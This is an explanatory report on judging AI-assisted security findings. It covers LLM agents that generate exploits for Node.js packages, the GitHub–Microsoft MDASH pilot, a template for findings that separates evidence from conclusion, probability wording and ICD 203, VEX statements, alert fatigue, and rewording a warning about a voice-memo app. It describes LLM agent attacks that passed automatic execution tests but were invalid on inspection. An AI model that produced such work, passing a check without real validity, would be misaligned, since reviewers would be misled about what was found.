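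An automatic test can pass attacks it should reject if it allows the wrong conditions. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, tested 260 recently released JavaScript packages. Their system flagged 112 as possibly vulnerable and produced attacks on 84 that passed an automatic execution test. The researchers then inspected those attacks by hand and accepted only 36.

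Many of the rejected attacks used internal code that outsiders can't reach, or replaced a missing part of the system with a fake one. In Ni and colleagues' tests on known vulnerabilities, a common mistake involved prototype pollution, a flaw that lets an attacker change a template shared by many objects in a program. In 34 of 41 invalid demonstrations, the agent had handed the template to the function it was testing, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. The researchers applied a strict standard and acknowledge that some of the rejected attacks may point to real flaws.

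The next table shows how many findings survived in the two studies that started with unverified ones.

| Study | Starting point | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | About 2,700 reports of possible bugs | 121 new bugs (about 4%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 112 flagged packages | 84 after the execution test (75%), 36 after inspection by hand (32%) |

The two results aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues started with a deliberately simple bug finder and discarded duplicates. Developers had confirmed 108 of their 121 bugs when the paper appeared, but many of the 121 weren't security flaws. Ni and colleagues had reported all 36 of their vulnerabilities but had received acknowledgments from only three maintainers, so their figure depends mostly on their own judgement.

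### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot that combined automatic scanning with human checks. The scan produced thousands of findings, but after the checks, only 99 reports were sent, all privately, to the maintainers of six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports. The rest were not all false, because some were duplicates.

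The pilot is named after MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness), a Microsoft system for finding vulnerabilities. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process. A Microsoft model scanned the projects, which included the web server Caddy and the image-processing program ImageMagick, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

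An earlier test suggested that MDASH's findings needed less human checking than this, but it used one small program with planted flaws, so it is weak evidence about large projects that people use. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that MDASH had found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in the program, with no false alarms. The raw findings in the pilot may have come from an earlier stage of the process, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

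By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems and released 14 of the fixes. At least 55 reports were therefore useful, but the others may have been waiting for attention, so the pilot doesn't yet show how many were wrong. GitHub and Microsoft chose the projects, and they have an interest in the result because Microsoft announced a new security model at the same time.

The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. That is roughly an hour for each report sent if one person at a time did the checking, or closer to seven hours if all seven worked together. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. The pilot reduced that burden partly by having Microsoft's paid staff do checks that the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, would otherwise have had to do.

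## Write a report that claims no more than was found

Whoever commissions a security report can prevent some overstatement by asking for findings that separate the evidence from the conclusion. An editor can put an existing report into the same form. The template below has six fields. The example uses the problem the code check found in the voice-memo app, whose backups include the place where the user saved each memo.

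| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the auditor observed, and where | The backup code uploads each saved memo with its location (give the file and line) |
| What it permits | Someone who opens the backup account can hear the memos and see where the user saved them |
| What nobody checked | Nobody ran the app or captured its traffic |
| Preconditions | The user has allowed location access and connected a backup account, and someone else can log in to it |
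| Evidence of misuse | Not looked for |
| Severity, with the reason | Low, because an outsider would first need to get into the account; higher if someone the user fears knows the password |

The entry for misuse is "not looked for" because an auditor who only reads code hasn't searched for victims or complaints, and "none found" would suggest that a search had been done.

A severity rating needs a reason because readers notice when the rating and its explanation don't match. In *SAFER* (2020), participants read automated risk reports about internet-connected devices. One saw a kettle rated "high risk" in red and suspected a mistake, because the text beside the rating didn't convey much concern. Another wanted the report to explain how to reduce the risk.

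The prompt should also allow "nothing found" and "could not inspect" as complete answers. Each should state what it covers, such as "nothing found in the app's own code; could not inspect two scrambled libraries". Otherwise, a reader may take "nothing found" to mean that the app is safe. This template is untested, but the revised checklist that cut GPT-5.4's false alarms on agent skills had a similar rule about missing files. The prompt shouldn't suggest that the software is harmless, because reassuring prompts can suppress real findings.

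### Match the wording to the evidence

An editor can often correct an overstated sentence by replacing it with one that the evidence supports. For a claim about recording, the wording might change as follows:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A permission in the manifest | "The app requests access to the microphone." |
| Recording code with no known path to it | "The app contains recording code, but the audit found nothing that runs it." |
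| Recording code with a path from a button | "The code starts a recording when the user presses Record." |
| A log from a test | "In a 20-minute test, the app recorded once, after the tester pressed Record." |
| A documented case | "A court record describes a man using the app to listen to his partner." |

### Why "could" doesn't repair a harm claim

Softening "the app enables stalking" to "the app could potentially enable stalking" makes the claim harder to disprove, but mostly because readers learn so little from it. The softer claim would be equally true of almost any reputable app with access to location, contacts or the microphone.

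A similar confusion arose in 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) says the announcement caused widespread alarm largely because it didn't make clear what the category meant. The category is based on whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. The phrase "could enable stalking" also leaves out how much the risk increases.

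When a report says only that an attack "could" happen, readers have to supply a probability themselves, and their estimates differ widely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. It also cites experiments in which people took the same words to mean a higher likelihood when the consequences were more severe. If that applies to security reports, "could enable stalking" will sound more probable than "could drain the battery", even if the writer meant the same likelihood by both.

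Language models don't use these words consistently either. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions. Their answers varied most for "possible", which they put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in a benchmark combining 20 studies of people. People's answers tended to fall either near zero or near 50%, so one reader may dismiss a "possible" harm while another thinks it is as likely as not.

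Writers also tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome. In the experiments in *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), participants who saw that a laptop's batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours typically wrote that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, the rare maximum. But people who read statements with "can" took them to describe probable outcomes. If a security report uses "can" for the worst case, readers may likewise think that case is probable.

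Even writers may overestimate the likelihood of an outcome they have called possible. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota showed participants a chart of projected sea levels and had one group complete the sentence "It is possible that the sea will rise … inches". On average, the rises this group chose occurred in 25% of the projections, but the same participants then judged those rises 58% likely.

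Some of that gap could come from reading "10 inches" as "at least 10 inches", which would make the chosen rises about 50% likely. But in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) found that only a minority read such predictions this way, and that those people didn't give higher estimates. They also found that people who could choose their own words mostly predicted ordinary outcomes, but still overestimated how likely those were. None of these experiments used security reports, so they can't show how far a reader would misjudge a particular warning.

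Asking a model for a more exact word may not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to describe the likelihood and the uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for choosing stronger likelihood words as the probabilities rose, but only 0.37 for describing uncertainty. Giving the models the correct summary figures didn't improve their choices. A code audit gives a model even less to work with, since there is usually no data on how often anyone misuses the app.

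A better fix is to replace "could" with the condition that makes the harm possible. "Anyone who knows the backup password can see where you saved each memo" still uses "can", but it includes the condition, so the reader can check whether it holds.

### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

American intelligence analysts also write about threats with incomplete evidence. Their standard is ICD 203, a directive published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It defines seven levels of likelihood, each with a percentage range. For example, "almost no chance" means 1–5%, "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%.

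Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the topic, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. To prevent confusion, ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and identify what would change their minds.

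A security report is better when it separates evidence from judgement, considers alternative explanations, and identifies what would change its conclusion. In the voice-memo report, "the app uploads locations" is evidence, while "users don't expect this" is a judgement. The developer may have wanted a restored memo to keep its label. Captured traffic going to an unknown server would change the conclusion.

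The likelihood scale is less suitable. Many claims about code are either true or false, and the scale has no term for 0% or 100%. An auditor who has read the manifest, for example, shouldn't write that the app "very likely" requests the microphone permission. For claims about misuse, the auditor rarely has a basis for any number, so choosing "unlikely" over "very unlikely" would suggest a precision that doesn't exist.

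A probability word can mislead even when it is based on a number. When malicious agent skills were rare, a skill flagged by skill-vetter had about a 2.3% chance of being malicious. On the ICD 203 scale, that is "almost no chance", but the risk may still be too high for someone with passwords to protect. On a hub under heavy attack, a flagged skill would be "likely" to be malicious. A report that uses the scale should therefore state the assumed share of malicious skills.

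A research note from the US National Intelligence University criticises ICD 203 for never defining confidence levels, which has left agencies to use them inconsistently. A security report can avoid this problem by giving the reason for its confidence or doubt instead of a level, as in "nobody ran the app, so this rests on the code alone".

### Standard reasons why a flaw doesn't matter

Software companies have a more specialised format, the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, for saying that a known flaw doesn't affect their product. It gives the product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five reasons for "not affected", shown here in plain words with examples based on CISA's.

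| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The component is absent | A product with no Java code can't have the Log4j flaw |
| The component is present, but the vulnerable code isn't | The flaw entered the component in a later version |
| The program never runs the vulnerable code | A program that used OpenSSL only for random numbers was safe from the Heartbleed flaw |
| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | The program passes it a fixed value and accepts no user input |
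| A built-in protection blocks the attack | The device has a firewall that blocks the attack and that the user can't change |

Documentation for DevGuard, a tool for managing vulnerabilities, advises working down the reasons in this order because the earlier ones are easier to verify. Tom Alrich, who took part in the group that drafted the CISA document, points out that the last three are difficult because they require someone to prove a negative (Alrich, 2023). To be sure that a program never runs some code, for instance, an auditor has to rule out every path to it, and automated tools often miss paths.

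These five reasons are useful because whoever dismisses a finding has to explain why. A reviewer who writes only "false positive" could mean any of the five, and a reader couldn't tell which. An auditor can also accurately mark an unresolved claim as "under investigation".

But VEX covers only known vulnerabilities and leaves out attacks that combine a flaw with future or unknown ones. It has no field for severity, according to the documentation for DefectDojo, a vulnerability management tool. It also has no status for software that works as its malicious developer intended. The supplier often writes the statement, so a stalkerware company could truthfully declare its product "not affected" by every known flaw. CISA says that readers may reject what a statement asserts, but the document containing this advice is now in CISA's archive of content that may be out of date.

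### Warnings that people stop reading

Cutting unsupported warnings from a report may also lead readers to take more notice of the rest. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most quantitative studies find people dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than they should. Researchers have attributed this to misunderstanding and to habituation, the tendency to respond less to something seen often.

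Professional analysts face the problem on a much larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested what false alarms do to the people who review them. Volunteers judged simulated alarms about someone logging in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. In one group's list, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other's, 86% were. The results cover 51 people:

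| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks caught | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Much of the fall from 80% to 33% came from the second list containing fewer attacks. Someone who escalated 85% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms on both lists would score about 81% on the first and 41% on the second. Both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time on average. The clearer effect was on time, since the second group took about 40% longer to review the same number of alarms. The share of attacks caught did not differ significantly, but the session lasted only about an hour, so the effect of months of false alarms was not tested.

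Habituation to warnings may begin quickly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning had already weakened the second time they saw it. According to the paper, people who get used to ignoring warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere.

Some warnings do work. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) calls modern browser warnings "extremely effective", citing a study of more than 25 million of them. But browsers interrupt people just as they are about to open a dangerous page. Such interruptions work better than warnings that people can passively overlook, and a line in a security report is easy to overlook.

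Unsupported claims of harm could plausibly teach readers to ignore security reports, but the 17 studies reviewed in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) don't establish this. None tested whether the effects of warnings lasted, and none formally measured whether people's trust in warnings matched how reliable the warnings were.

### The voice-memo sentence, rewritten

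In the original sentence, the app "can secretly record conversations and track users, enabling stalking". The replacement should depend on the reader, because readers differ in what they can do about the problem.

An app store reviewer has to decide whether the app's behaviour matches its listing, and can order more tests:

> The code starts a recording only when the user presses "Record". It attaches one location to each saved memo and uploads both to a backup account the user has connected. The audit found no other use of the microphone, location or network. Nobody has run the app. Could you check whether the listing and the backup screen tell users that backups include locations?

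The developer can change the design:

> Backups include each memo's location, so anyone who can log in to the backup account can see where the user was when they saved it. Users may not expect this. The app should leave locations out of backups unless the user chooses to include them, and should request only an approximate location if the label doesn't need to be exact.

An ordinary user needs to know what the app saves, who could see it and what to do:

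> This app is designed to record only when you press "Record". If you allow location access, it also saves where you were and includes that place in your backup. Anyone who can open your phone or backup account can hear your memos and see those places, so it's worth checking who else can log in. You can keep places out of new memos by turning off the app's location access in your phone's settings, but old memos will keep theirs. This advice comes from reading the app's code, and nobody has tested the app itself.

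### When cautious wording could hide a danger

Someone whose partner is monitoring them might read a calm paragraph about backups and not realise it applies to them, whereas the word "stalking" might have caught their attention.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) examined security notices sent to website operators, and suggests that fuller explanations may have made the problem seem less urgent by giving a more nuanced view of the risk. The results had other possible causes, and the study couldn't determine which was right. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the chance of being wrong.

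But a report can convey urgency without accusing anyone by stating what the software makes possible and giving a protective step. "Anyone who knows your backup password can see where you saved each memo" should mean more to a person with a controlling partner than "this app could enable stalking", because it tells them what the partner could see and how. The warning also holds for dual-use apps, since it doesn't depend on what the developer or the partner intends. Researchers could fairly easily test whether more people would act on a warning worded this way.

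The report can also address people at risk directly: "If you think someone is monitoring you, contact a domestic abuse service from a device they can't access before you change any settings." The order matters because a sudden loss of access could alert the person doing the monitoring. Readers can judge for themselves whether this advice applies to them, and it doesn't claim that the app is spying on them.

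Auditors should hedge only where the evidence is weak. Suppose an auditor finds that an app disguises itself as a system service and, in a test, sends the phone's location to someone else's account every five minutes. The auditor should state this in the report without adding "potentially", which would understate the finding, and explain how the phone's owner can get help.
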